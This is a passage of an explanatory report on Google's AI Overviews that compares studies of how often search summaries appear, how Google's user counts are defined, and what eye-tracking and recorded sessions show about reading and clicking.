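# AI summaries in search results: how often people see them, read them and click past them

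## What an AI search summary is, and what counts as seeing or reading one

An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine puts on its results page without the user asking for one. Google's version, the AI Overview, has been part of default search in the United States since May 2024. In June 2026 Google claimed that it had over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Android Authority's *Google will let websites opt out of AI Overviews*. Google, publishers and researchers disagree about how much people read these summaries and what they click afterwards, partly because the figures count different events.

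### From query to summary

Google adds a summary to the results of an ordinary query when its systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful", according to its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google also says that it holds summaries back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. These criteria are loose, and Google publishes no thresholds or list of topics, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, so outsiders can only send in queries and see what comes back. Full questions bring up a summary far more often than strings of keywords do, so people who search in full sentences will see more summaries.

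When the software produces a summary, a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the text from web pages that Google's search systems retrieve. The summary links to some of those pages as sources. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

The summary usually appears above the organic results, which are the unpaid links in the ranked list, although Google's own advertisements sometimes appear above it. 9to5Google (2024) noted at launch that the summary pushes the links down the page, sometimes out of view. Long summaries stop after the opening lines, and a "Show more" button opens the rest. In April 2025, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), desktop browsers highlighted up to three sources beside the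 text, with a "Show all" button for the others. Phones might display no sources until the user pressed "Show more", so a phone user could read the start of an answer without having a source to click.

The layout also keeps changing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) reports that the source cards change when the user clicks a link icon, and that repeating the same query a minute later may return different cards. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reports that the first link inside the text fell in the first third of the answer about half the time, down from over 75% a few months before. Any rate of cited-source clicks (clicks on the links that a summary gives as its sources) therefore applies only to the layout in use the month it was measured.

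### Rollout, and the difference from AI Mode

According to MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches*, AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, and Google tested them on a subset of ordinary users in March 2024. They launched in the US on 14 May 2024, when Google's head of Search announced them in the blog post *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024). Her figures for the rollout, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*, were hundreds of millions of users that week and over a billion people by the end of the year.

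According to PhoneArena's *Google finally lets websites opt out of AI Search*, Google expanded AI Overviews to more than 100 countries later in 2024. Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier audit, give seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025; the first number presumably comes from a snapshot taken before the expansion. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) note in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that Google began to make AI Overviews a default in the European Union only in early 2025. That delay gives researchers a comparison group for 2024.

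AI Mode is a separate, conversational interface in which an AI answer replaces the usual list of links. According to Google's description, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*, the software splits a question into subtopics and searches for them all at the same time, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. Users originally had to choose AI Mode, whereas AI Overviews appear without being requested. This distinction has been less clear since early 2026, because a follow-up question typed under an AI Overview now leads into AI Mode. Google is still changing how users reach AI Mode, and in November 2026 it was testing a results page without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

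### Whether a user can switch summaries off

Google says on its help page that AI Overviews are a core feature, like knowledge panels (the fact boxes about a person, place or thing), and that users cannot turn such features off. After making a search, users can select the Web filter, available since the 2024 launch, to see only text links.

*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two further workarounds. Adding "-ai" to the end of a query removes the summary, because Google excludes any word with a hyphen before it. The user has to type it every time, and it works poorly for searches about AI. Chrome users can also make the Web filter their default through a custom search-engine entry. When Corbett did this, she lost the top news stories, the fact boxes, many of the search bar's suggestions and its calculator.

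Some other controls do less than they seem to. A switch in Search Labs, Google's testbed, turns off only experimental features. A setting that appeared around the start of December 2026 concerns whether Google may train its models on material from a user's search history. The opt-out that reached all websites in September 2026 lets a site's owner keep its pages out of AI answers, but gives readers no control. On 3 November 2026 Google said that Search would be off by default for American schools using its classroom software, and that administrators could turn it on. Google described this as "more choice, not less". ETV Bharat's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026) explains that AI is part of Search, so a school that refuses AI altogether loses Search as well.

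People who avoid summaries have made an effort to do so, and they probably differ from other people in other ways too. Comparing the two groups' clicks would therefore be a weak test of how summaries affect clicking. The Web filter also removes the older answer boxes, so its results page is plainer than the one most people saw in 2023.

### The page before AI Overviews

Long before 2024, Google was answering questions on its own results page with featured snippets, which are excerpts from a single website shown prominently at the top of the page. An AI Overview differs in that a model writes the text by combining several sources.

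Chapekis and colleagues trace such features back more than a decade. They cite earlier research which found that the features can capture attention, affect how credible users find a source, and lower click-through rates (clicks on a link divided by the number of times it appeared). The earlier study closest to theirs is *Google the Gatekeeper* (2023), in which Gleason, Hu, Robertson and Wilson used participants' browsing data to study featured snippets and other extracted results.

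In May 2024 Hema Budaraju, a manager at Google, told Search Engine Roundtable that links in AI Overviews got more clicks than a normal result. She compared them to featured snippets, which she said also have a higher click-through rate. Her claim and the research that seems to contradict it can both be true, because she was talking about one link and the research covers the whole page. In an invented example, a page of plain links gets 60 clicks per 100 searches, and no single link gets more than 20. When an answer box is added, the link inside it gets 25 clicks and all the others together get 20. That link gets more clicks than any link on the old page, but total clicks fall from 60 to 45.

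When a study compares results pages with and without an AI Overview, the page without one may still have a featured snippet, a fact box and advertisements. The difference between the two is the effect of adding an AI Overview to a page that already answered some questions.

### From display to click

After Google produces a summary, several things may happen before the user leaves, and each provides a different kind of evidence.

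| Step | What happens | What can record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | Google's software returns a summary for the query | A program that sends queries and saves the pages |
| On screen | Part of the summary is in the visible window | A screen recording |
| Looked at | The user's eyes rest on it | An eye tracker, which logs fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) |
| Read | The user takes in the words | Nothing directly; researchers infer it from eye movements, recall or what people report |
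| Expanded | The user presses "Show more" or "Show all" | A log of taps and clicks |
| Source clicked | The user opens a page that the summary cites | A browsing panel (people who let researchers record the pages they visit), or Google's logs |
| Another result clicked | The user opens a different link on the page | A browsing panel, or Google's logs |
| Session ended | The user stops browsing | A browsing panel, with some rule about time |

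People don't always take these steps in order. They can click a link without having read the summary, or press "Show more" before reading any of it. Evidence about one step can't be treated as evidence about the next.

Even the top two rows can differ. Xu and colleagues left out seven queries because the page's code contained a message, hidden from users, saying that no AI Overview was available. Their program also pressed "Show more" on the summaries it found to save the full text, so its records contain everything a user could have opened, which may be much more than was on view.

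Google's own counts have a similar problem. Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, counts "impressions" of links, which show where a link was on the page but not whether anyone looked at it. A link inside an AI Overview earns an impression only once the user has scrolled or expanded it into view. An ordinary result earns one when the page loads, even if the user never scrolls that far, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive. In AI Mode, a follow-up question counts as a new query. Search Engine Journal warns against combining these counts into one click-through rate. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began to list clicks from its AI features separately only on 1 December 2026, which fills in one row of the table.

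The last row depends on how Chapekis and colleagues define the end of a session. They count a session as over when the user exits the browser for five seconds or more, so answering a text message could end one.

A log of searches, summaries and clicks can't show whether someone read a summary. For example, a woman types "can you freeze cooked rice" into her phone. The page opens with an AI Overview, its first lines visible and its sources hidden behind "Show more". Half a minute later she locks the phone, and the log records a search, a summary and no click. She may have read the first line and got her answer, or scrolled past the summary and found the answer in the preview text under an ordinary link. She may also have been interrupted before she looked at anything, or read the whole summary, not believed it and phoned her sister. The log is the same in all four cases, but she read at least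 part of the summary in only two.

This was a zero-click search, one after which the user clicks no link to an outside site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe two interpretations of such searches. Publishers argue that the summary replaces a visit. Google argues that summaries make searching easier, leave users more satisfied and send them to helpful pages through the links. A log with no click in it is not evidence that the woman would have clicked without the summary, as the publishers' argument requires, or that she was satisfied, as Google's requires.

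### Per search, per person, per keyword

A headline claim that summaries appear "X% of the time" may refer to a share of searches, people or tracked keywords. Suppose 100 people make ten searches each in a week, and 150 of the 1,000 searches bring up a summary. The share of searches, called the trigger rate, is 15%. If those 150 searches came from 80 different people, 80% of people were shown a summary that week. Now suppose a marketing firm searches once for each of the 500 keywords it tracks and gets a summary for 200, or 40%. That figure depends heavily on who drew up the keyword list, because each keyword counts once however often people search for it.

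All three numbers describe the same week. The same choice arises with real data. The panel that Chapekis and colleagues studied had 900 adults, who made 91,121 visits to Google search pages with 68,879 distinct queries.

Clicks need similar care, because two quantities multiply:

outbound clicks = number of searches × clicks per search

Reid's launch post said that people with AI Overviews use Search more, which is a claim about the number of searches. Studies of what people do after a search mostly measure clicks per search. If clicks per search fall by 20%, searches must rise by 25% for the web as a whole to get as many visits as before. Even then, an individual site can lose visits if its share of the clicks falls.

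Clicks per search is itself an average over pages with and without a summary. If *s* is the trigger rate, *a* the clicks per search on pages with a summary and *b* the clicks per search on pages without one, then

clicks per search = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In an invented example where *s* is 20%, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, the average is 0.46, compared with 0.5 if every page had performed like those without a summary. The gap is 40% on the affected pages but 8% overall, and a headline could use either number. Both numbers measure the effect of summaries only if the two groups of searches would have drawn the same clicks without them. That is doubtful, because questions trigger summaries much more often than other queries do.

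The number of searches can also change for reasons that have little to do with demand. If someone asks AI Mode a question and three follow-ups, then opens one link, Google counts four queries and one click. If a single search had led to the same click, Google would have counted one query and one click. Clicks per search is a quarter as high in the first case, though the website gets one visit either way.

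## How often searches and searchers get a summary

Published estimates of how often US searches trigger an AI Overview range from 8% to 95%, depending mostly on which queries the researchers sent. For searches that people made themselves, the estimates were 18% in spring 2025 and 41 or 42% in early 2026.

### Rates on people's own searches

The 18% comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers the same panel as the paper by Chapekis and colleagues. The researchers knew what the panelists had typed into Google in March 2025 but did not have the results pages. They used a scraping service to repeat every search in April, and 12,593 of the 68,879 distinct searches returned a summary.

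The 18% figure describes how Google answered March's queries in April, by which time some summaries may have appeared or disappeared. It also counts each distinct query once, even if panelists made it many times. If the repeats were mostly people typing the name of a site they use every day, fewer than 18% of visits had a summary. Google called the study's set of queries "skewed" and unrepresentative of Search traffic, PPC Land reported.

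In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a desktop Chrome extension to record US volunteers' results pages as they loaded. Between 7 January and 10 February 2026, Google produced a summary for about 42% of 70,132 searches by 770 people. As part of an experiment, the extension hid the summaries from about half of these people but still recorded when Google had produced one. The rate was 43% in the group that saw summaries and 41% in the group that did not. According to PPC Land, a June revision of the paper reports an overall rate of 41% across 68,089 searches.

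These volunteers came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had to have visited Google at least ten times in the previous 20 days. They averaged about 91 searches in two weeks. Pew's panelists who used Google averaged about 106 distinct searches in a month, so the volunteers were probably heavier searchers. Agarwal and Sen also removed 19 people who rated search results for Google as paid work, since their searches were unlike ordinary consumers' searches. Other paid online work could also skew what volunteers search for.

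### Rates on chosen queries

Google returned an AI summary for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent it for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. The queries came from ORCAS, a public collection of real searches released in 2020. The researchers sent them on 7 and 8 December 2025 through a commercial service that imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) report the highest overall US rate, 67%, in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran the same 11,372 queries in autumn 2024 and around the start of September 2025. About 89% of the queries came from three collections, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and Quora Question Pairs. The last contains questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, rather than searches. Aral and colleagues classed 7,560 of their queries, or two thirds, as questions. Agarwal and Sen suggest that this choice of queries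 explains why their own rate was lower.

Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate for queries trending on Google. Their program sent 55,393 of these queries from Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% returned a summary. Over half the queries were about sport, where the rate was 9.8%. Some queries trended for several days, and counting each of those once raises the overall rate to 16%.

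Grossman and colleagues also tested trending queries in December 2025 and got summaries for 8.1% of them. The rate was 4.8% for queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones, which fits Google's statement that it holds summaries back on fast-changing topics. One summary named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place.

| Source | When | Place and device | What they counted | Share with a summary |
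| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Searches from March 2025, run again in April | US; panelists' tracked devices, then a scraper | 68,879 distinct searches by panelists | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January to February 2026 | US; desktop Chrome | 70,132 searches by 770 volunteers | 42% (41% after revision) |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | US; simulated phone | 5,000 real queries from an older collection | 51.5% |
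| Aral and colleagues | October to November 2024, then August to September 2025 | US; simulated location | 11,372 queries, two thirds of them questions | 42%, then 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | March to April 2026 | US; fresh Chrome browser | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |

### Which queries bring up a summary

Longer queries are more likely to get a summary. In Pew's data, 8% of searches of one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. The increase isn't perfectly steady. Xu and colleagues got summaries for 10% of one-word queries, 3.4% of two-word queries and 58% of queries with six words or more. Pew also found summaries for 36% of searches with both a noun and a verb, which it used as a rough sign of a full sentence.

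Question words make a bigger difference. Pew found summaries for 60% of searches that began with words such as "who", "what" or "why". Xu and colleagues found them for 64.7% of questions, against 9.5% of other queries. Their rate was 84% for queries beginning with "how" but 48% for those beginning with "who", perhaps because a name or a fact box often answers a "who" question. Aral and colleagues found summaries for 74% of questions, averaged over seven countries in 2025. The three sources' rates for questions (60%, 64.7% and 74%) are much closer together than their overall rates (18%, 13.7% and 67%).

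The mix of queries can account for much of the difference in the overall rates. Only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions. If two thirds had been questions, as in the set that Aral and colleagues used, and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been

0.665 × 64.7% + 0.335 × 9.5% ≈ 46%

instead of 13.7%. This is a calculation from the published rates, and Xu and colleagues did not run such a test.

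People who type questions also want different things from people who type keywords, so wording explains only part of the gap between the two groups. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions and had a language model cut them down to keywords, shortening "when was the first cell phone call made" to "first cell phone call", for example. The share that got an AI summary fell from 86.2% to 76.5%, so the question form added about ten percentage points on this set. The far larger gap among trending queries must come mostly from what people were asking about.

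Purpose matters in the same way. An informational search seeks an answer, a navigational search seeks a particular site, and a transactional search aims at buying or doing something. In the revised paper by Agarwal and Sen, as Search Engine Journal reports, summaries appeared for 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones. PPC Land gives the three groups' shares of all searches as 71%, 18% and 12%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Together these figures reproduce the overall rate:

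0.71 × 53% + 0.18 × 15% + 0.12 × 6% ≈ 41%

On these numbers, about 92% of summaries appear on informational searches. UCLA Anderson Review gives a higher figure, 99.9%, but that is a share of the keywords that trigger summaries, not of searches.

A query's topic affects the rate less predictably. Among the trending queries, the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. It was 7.5% for politics, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that Google is cautious about the subject. Grossman and colleagues got summaries for 93.8% of their political queries, which all asked "What is the politician [name] known for?" about a member of Congress or a recent runner-up. Google seems much more willing to summarise a politician's career in response to a direct question than to summarise the day's political news.

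Lists of searches on a single subject can produce very high rates. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues (2025) that found summaries on 84% of results pages for baby care and pregnancy. Grossman and colleagues found them for 94.6% of complex questions from Reddit and 17.4% of product searches typed into Amazon. None of these figures is an estimate of how often an ordinary search returns a summary.

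### Growth, devices and signing in

Aral and colleagues provide the best evidence of growth because they sent identical queries both times. The share of US queries that returned an AI summary rose from 42% to 67% in about ten months, so Google must have changed something, regardless of any change in what people search for.

The rise in the rate for real searches, from 18% to about 41%, is harder to explain because the people, queries and method changed as well as the date. If the rate in Pew's data had grown in the same proportion as the US rate that Aral and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 29%. But across their seven countries, the rate for questions rose by half, while the rate for statements (queries that were neither questions nor site names) nearly tripled. Applying the growth for statements to Pew's 18% would give about 50%. Since people type a lot of keywords, growth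 alone could plausibly explain the whole gap, though differences between the two groups of people may have contributed.

The steepest rise was for queries about Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues link it to an executive order on online speech that President Trump signed in January 2025, and write that the change came "almost overnight". Their evidence is weak, because two snapshots ten months apart can't show when or why the rate changed, and only 74 of the queries were about Covid. Google may instead have stopped treating Covid as a fast-changing topic.

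The type of device seems to matter little when the queries stay the same. Grossman and colleagues repeated a tenth of their queries with desktop settings, and summaries appeared for 52.2% of the ORCAS queries, against 51.5% on the simulated phone. People may still search for different things on their phones, which would change how often they see a summary. Agarwal and Sen recorded only desktop searches, so their 41% can't show whether this happens.

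The effect of signing in to a Google account on how often summaries appear is still unknown. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser profile with no cookies for every query and list differences between user profiles as an open question. Grossman and colleagues compared their automated results with those from an author's signed-in browser for 100 queries. The sources in the summaries matched about as well as they did between two automated runs, scoring 0.67 in both cases on a scale where 1 means identical lists. This suggests that signing in has little effect on which sources appear, but the comparison didn't test whether signed-in people get summaries more often.

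### From 18% of searches to 58% of people

In the same month in which 18% of searches produced a summary, 58% of Pew's 900 panelists made at least one such search.

If every search had the same independent chance *p* of producing a summary, a person who made *n* searches would meet at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each search has an 18% chance of producing a summary, the chance of getting at least one is 63% after five searches and 86% after ten. After 106 searches, the average for panelists who used Google, it is virtually certain.

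The actual share was lower, partly because not everyone used Google. The regressions that Chapekis and colleagues ran cover all the panel's visits to Google results pages, and only 647 panelists made any. The other 253 had no Google search on a tracked device that month, though some may have searched on another device. The share among people who did search is then:

58% of 900 = 522 people

522 ÷ 647 ≈ 81%

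This 81% is a calculation from Pew's numbers, not a figure Pew published, and it assumes that the 58% is an unweighted share of the panelists. If Pew weighted the 58% to match the US population, the true share of searchers could differ somewhat.

That leaves about one searcher in five who saw no summary, when the formula predicts almost none. Some people search far less than the average of 106 times, and someone who makes only three searches has a 45% chance of seeing a summary at the 18% rate. People also search for different things. Someone who uses Google mainly to reach a bank or an email account will make many searches that are each unlikely to produce a summary.

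The 522 people who got summaries averaged about 24 searches that produced one (12,593 ÷ 522), or a little under one a day. A few heavy searchers probably raise that average, so the typical person would have got fewer.

By early 2026, the share of searches that showed a summary was more than twice as high as in Pew's data. The share of searchers who see a summary each month can't have doubled, because it was already about 81%. Further growth mostly means that the same people see summaries more often.

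### What Google's user counts measure

Google reports the reach of AI Overviews as a number of people. PPC Land gave 1.5 billion monthly users in July 2025, but Xu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2 billion that Google published that same month, so the lower number was probably an older one. By June 2026 Google claimed more than 2.5 billion.

A monthly user of AI Overviews may only have run a search, since the summaries appear without being requested, whereas a monthly user of an app has at least opened it. The count includes people who got one summary in a month and scrolled past it, as well as people who read several every day. It may also count someone with two devices twice, depending on how Google recognises people who aren't signed in.

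The number of people who see a Google summary each month rises when Google switches summaries on in another country, even if people elsewhere see no more of them than before. It barely changes when summaries become more frequent in a country where most people already see at least one a month. A user count for AI Mode would measure something different, because people mostly have to choose to open it. Adding the two counts would also count many people twice.

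Google's counts therefore can't settle its dispute with Pew over how common summaries are. Aral and colleagues propose that search companies publish each quarter the share of queries that get AI summaries, by country and topic. Outsiders could then check whether Pew's queries were as unusual as Google claimed.

### Other countries and other search engines

Aral and colleagues also provide the widest evidence from outside the United States. They tested seven countries in 2024. In October and November 2025 they sent their queries with location settings for 236 more countries and territories, and they found summaries in 229 of the 243. The increase from 7 to 229 exaggerates the growth because they tested far fewer places in 2024.

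In most places with summaries, including Switzerland, Ukraine and Rwanda, between 55% and 70% of queries returned one. The rate was 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no summaries. The rate rose in every country tested in both years. Relative to 2024, it rose by 44% in the UK, 54% in India and 82% in Brazil. By 2025, a query's country predicted whether a summary would appear better than its style or topic did.

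All of these queries were in English, however, so a rate for Japan or Brazil shows what Google returned for an English query that appeared to come from there. Most people in those countries search in another language, which can make a large difference. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which compares Google with the Chinese search engine Baidu, reports that the availability of summaries varied substantially between the two engines and between Chinese and English queries.

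There is less evidence about Microsoft's Bing, which now also includes AI answers. Pew studied only Google because it could not reliably identify summaries on other search engines. Grossman and colleagues collected results from Bing but compared only its ordinary links with Google's.

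## What eye tracking and recorded search sessions show about reading

Trigger rates don't measure whether anyone looks at a summary, so researchers have tracked people's eyes, recorded their screens and asked them to talk while they search. In one laboratory experiment, people looked at AI Overviews for nearly twice as long as at the ten links below them, long enough to read perhaps two thirds of the words. But they were doing set tasks, so they may well have read more than they would have at home.

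### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films the reflection of light on the cornea, and its software calculates where on the screen the person is looking. As people read, their eyes jump from point to point along a line of text, pausing between jumps. The fixation time for a region of the page, such as the summary or the first link, is the total length of the pauses that fall inside it.

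Eye-tracking researchers have to decide how long the eye must pause for the pause to count as looking. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, counted pauses of 60 milliseconds or more. Earlier researchers had suggested a minimum of 200 milliseconds, but Wu and colleagues found that people read results pages too fast for that. A higher minimum discards some of the looking time, so laboratories that use different minimums can report different totals for the same behavior.

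Eye trackers also have a margin of error. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), which deals with AI Overviews, used a tracker accurate to 0.5 to 0.8 degrees. At the study's viewing distance of 65 centimetres, that is an error of 6 to 9 millimetres on the screen, enough to mistake one line of text for the next. The tracker could show that someone was looking at the summary, but not reliably which words they were looking at.

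A long look doesn't prove that the person understood the text, either. They may be interested, confused or thinking about something else. Allawati and colleagues found that people spent more time on the links in tasks where they rated the results as less relevant (a correlation of −0.33). Wu and colleagues deliberately showed people some useless answers. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, two American health programmes, the useless answer warned about callers who ask for financial information. People looked at such answers for 6.5 seconds on average, and an eye tracker records that time as attention, just as it would for a good answer.

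### Time on the summary and on the links

Allawati and colleagues tested 36 people at RMIT University in Melbourne in November and December 2025. Everyone did the same ten tasks, each of which began with a short story that gave them a reason to search, such as wondering whether they gave less to charity than the average American. They then clicked a link that ran a prewritten query and saw an imitation of a Google results page, with an AI Overview above ten links. The researchers modelled these pages on real ones they had saved in January 2025. People could open the links, take as long as they liked and move on when they felt they had what they needed.

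On average, people fixated on a results page for a total of 45.7 seconds. They spent 27.3 seconds of that on the summary and 14.8 on all ten links together, although the links took up 2.7 times as much area and contained 2.8 times as many words. Time on the summary varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 seconds, so someone who averaged only ten seconds on it wouldn't have been unusual.

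Looking time per word averaged 170 milliseconds for the summary, 99.5 for the first link and 70 for the second. For all ten links together, it was 34. Each link on its own has a higher average than that, presumably because the averages for individual links leave out people who never looked at them. The tenth link's average, for example, includes only 25 of the 36 people. Including everyone would widen the gap between the summary and the lower links.

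Position probably explains some of the attention the summary got. People looked about four times as long at the part of the page they could see without scrolling as at the rest, even though that part was only 44% of the page. But position can't be the whole explanation. Allawati and colleagues cite an older experiment by Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell (2010) in which people looked most at the first ordinary result even though advertisements stood above it. Allawati and colleagues speculate that people looked at the summaries because the content interested them, but their experiment can't settle this because every page had a summary at the top.

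The gap between the time people spent on the summary and on the links varied with the type of task. A colleague sorted the ten tasks by the kind of thinking they required, using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from education. In "remember" tasks, which involve retrieving a piece of knowledge, people spent 32.9 seconds on the summary and 13.5 on the links. In "analyse" tasks, which involve breaking information into parts and relating them, they spent 26.0 and 14.1 seconds. In "understand" tasks, which involve interpreting and summarising, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.127).

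People plausibly pay the most attention to a summary when they want a fact that it can simply state. But the study had ten tasks in three categories of unequal size, so one or two unusual topics could have produced the pattern. Allawati and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and recommend further work.

### Trust, usefulness and the missing links

After the tasks, 33 of the participants wrote about whether they found the summaries or the links more trustworthy and more useful. Fifteen trusted the links more, 12 trusted the summaries more, and 6 gave mixed answers or saw no difference. For usefulness, 15 preferred the summaries and 12 the links. Only two people chose one as more trustworthy and the other as more useful. Most of the others whose two answers differed had a preference on one question and were neutral on the other.

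Nearly all the people who trusted the summaries mentioned convenience. Those who did not trust them gave more varied reasons, such as the lack of a human author, the risk of errors and not knowing which pages the software had summarised. Eight people mentioned the need to check a summary against other results. The group looked at the summaries for nearly twice as long as at the links but was far from convinced by them, and people may have spent some of that time checking them.

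Four people complained that the AI didn't cite its sources. Real AI Overviews do, but Allawati and colleagues had removed the source links because they didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment. This probably lowered trust in the summaries. It may also have changed where people looked, since anyone who wanted to check a claim had to use the ordinary links below. It also meant the experiment couldn't measure clicks on cited sources.

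The participants weren't typical searchers. About three quarters were 28 or younger, all had a university degree, and more than half said they used AI chatbots or similar tools a lot. People often change their query or search again when the results are poor, but the participants couldn't. The researchers also left out health and politics to avoid upsetting anyone, and picked only queries for which Google returned a summary.

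In *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) also used eye tracking to study trust in Google's AI Overviews at HAW Hamburg, a university of applied sciences in Germany. The programme of SEASON (2026), a conference on search engines and society, lists their talk for September 2026. Visual cues are worth studying because the complaints in Melbourne suggest that some people notice when a summary shows no sources.

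### The first link with and without an answer above it

Every page in the Melbourne study had a summary, so Allawati and colleagues used an older experiment by Wu and colleagues to see what people do without one. In it, 30 people answered 20 questions taken from real Bing searches, such as "what can cause a rash?". Six saw pages with only the ten links. Twelve saw the same links below a single short answer, which was useful for half the questions and useless for the rest. The other 12 saw a set of five answers that they could click through.

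When people saw only links, the first link got 31% of their fixation time on the page. It got 20% when there was one useful answer above it, and 9% in the newer experiment, where it was below an AI Overview. Allawati and colleagues suggest that an AI Overview in effect moves the first link down to fourth or fifth place, since links in those places got 11% and 7% of the time on a page without an answer. They warn that the two experiments differed in set-up, pages and participants.

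A link's share of the time on a page can fall because people spend less time on the link or because they spend more time on something else, so the shares should also be read with caution. Multiplying each share by the total time on the page gives a rough number of seconds.

| What was above the links | Source | Share of looking time on the answer | Share on the first link | Seconds on the first link (calculated) | Seconds on all ten links |
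| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Wu and colleagues | – | 31% | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| One useful answer | Wu and colleagues | 50% | 20% | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| An AI Overview | Allawati and colleagues | 59% | 9% | 4.1 | 14.8 |

The first link got about four seconds in all three cases. Its share fell because people spent extra time on the answer. The fourth link on a page without an answer got only about 1.4 seconds, so the first link didn't drop to fourth place when measured in seconds. The comparison between the two experiments is weak for the reasons that Allawati and colleagues give. But the first two rows come from a single experiment with the same questions and links, and the time on the first link hardly changed between them, although the lower links lost time.

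AI Overviews took up much more time than the older answers, apparently because they were longer. The useful answers that Wu and colleagues showed averaged about 55 words, and people looked at them for 9.5 seconds, or about 174 milliseconds per word. The figure for AI Overviews is 170 milliseconds per word, and dividing 27.3 seconds by that gives a typical length of about 160 words. On this rough measure, people spent about the same time on each word of an AI-written summary as on each word of a passage copied from a website.

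Clicks changed much more than looking did. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people opened 2.4 results per question and spent 85 seconds on those pages when they saw only links. When they saw a useful answer, they opened 1.6 results and spent 55 seconds. The share of questions for which they opened nothing rose from under 2% to 14%. So people can look at the first link for as long as before and still make fewer visits to websites.

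Even the useless answers reduced visits a little. People opened nothing for 5% of the questions that came with a useless answer, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they sometimes trusted the answer box too much. With groups as small as 6 and 12 people, though, one or two people could account for the difference between 2% and 5%.

### How many words the time would cover

Looking time can be turned into a rough estimate of how much of a summary people read. In a review of 190 studies, Brysbaert (2019) put the average speed of adults reading English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute. That gives

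60,000 milliseconds ÷ 238 words ≈ 252 milliseconds per word

and the time that people in Melbourne spent on the summaries was

170 ÷ 252 ≈ 67%

of what reading every word once at that speed would take. For a summary of 160 words, it would cover about 108. By the same method, people spent enough time on the first link to read about 40% of its text.

An estimate based on the participants' own reading speed agrees fairly well with the first. They took about 15 seconds to read each of the stories that introduced the tasks. The story about charitable donations has 52 words. If that length was typical, they read at about 290 milliseconds per word and could have read about 59% of the summary text in the time they spent on it.

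Both estimates are rough. They assume people read some of the words at normal speed and ignored the rest. Someone who skimmed the whole summary, or who read the first third twice, could have had the same looking time, and the eye tracker wasn't precise enough to tell these cases apart. Reading speeds include the time the eyes spend moving, but fixation time doesn't. Adding the 3.2 seconds of eye movement that Allawati and colleagues recorded on the summary raises the first estimate to about three quarters.

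The time people spent also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 107 milliseconds per word. A person one standard deviation above the average spent 277 milliseconds per word, enough to read everything with a little time left over. A person one standard deviation below spent 63 milliseconds, enough to read a quarter of the text. The group probably included people who read whole summaries and people who barely started them, so few of them may have read about two thirds.

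### Scroll depth and clicks in recorded sessions

A larger study with less exact measurements seems to show much less reading. The marketing writer Kevin Indig designed it with Eric van Buskirk and reported the results in Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, published in May 2025. Two companies that sell marketing services sponsored the study. The headline gives 70 US participants, but the description of the method gives 69, of whom 42 used phones and 27 used desktop computers.

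The participants searched Google on their own devices while software recorded their screens and voices. They did eight tasks, such as finding out how to waterproof fabric boots or how to move money from PayPal to a bank, and said aloud what they were thinking. Six of the tasks usually brought up an AI Overview. Three reviewers watched the videos and noted how far each participant scrolled, what they clicked and what they said. The reviewers made notes only about parts of the page that held a participant's attention for about five seconds or more.

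That rule affects every figure in the study. Indig writes of about 400 encounters with AI Overviews, but the analysis covers about 350. In some of the missing encounters, the person may have gone past the summary in under five seconds. If so, the results describe people who had already stopped to look.

Participants pressed "Show more" in 88% of cases, according to Growth Memo. The median scroll depth was 30%, where 0% means not scrolling inside the summary at all and 100% means reaching the bottom. Coders judged that 86% of participants skimmed. Frequent expanding is compatible with shallow scrolling because people often open a text before deciding whether to read it.

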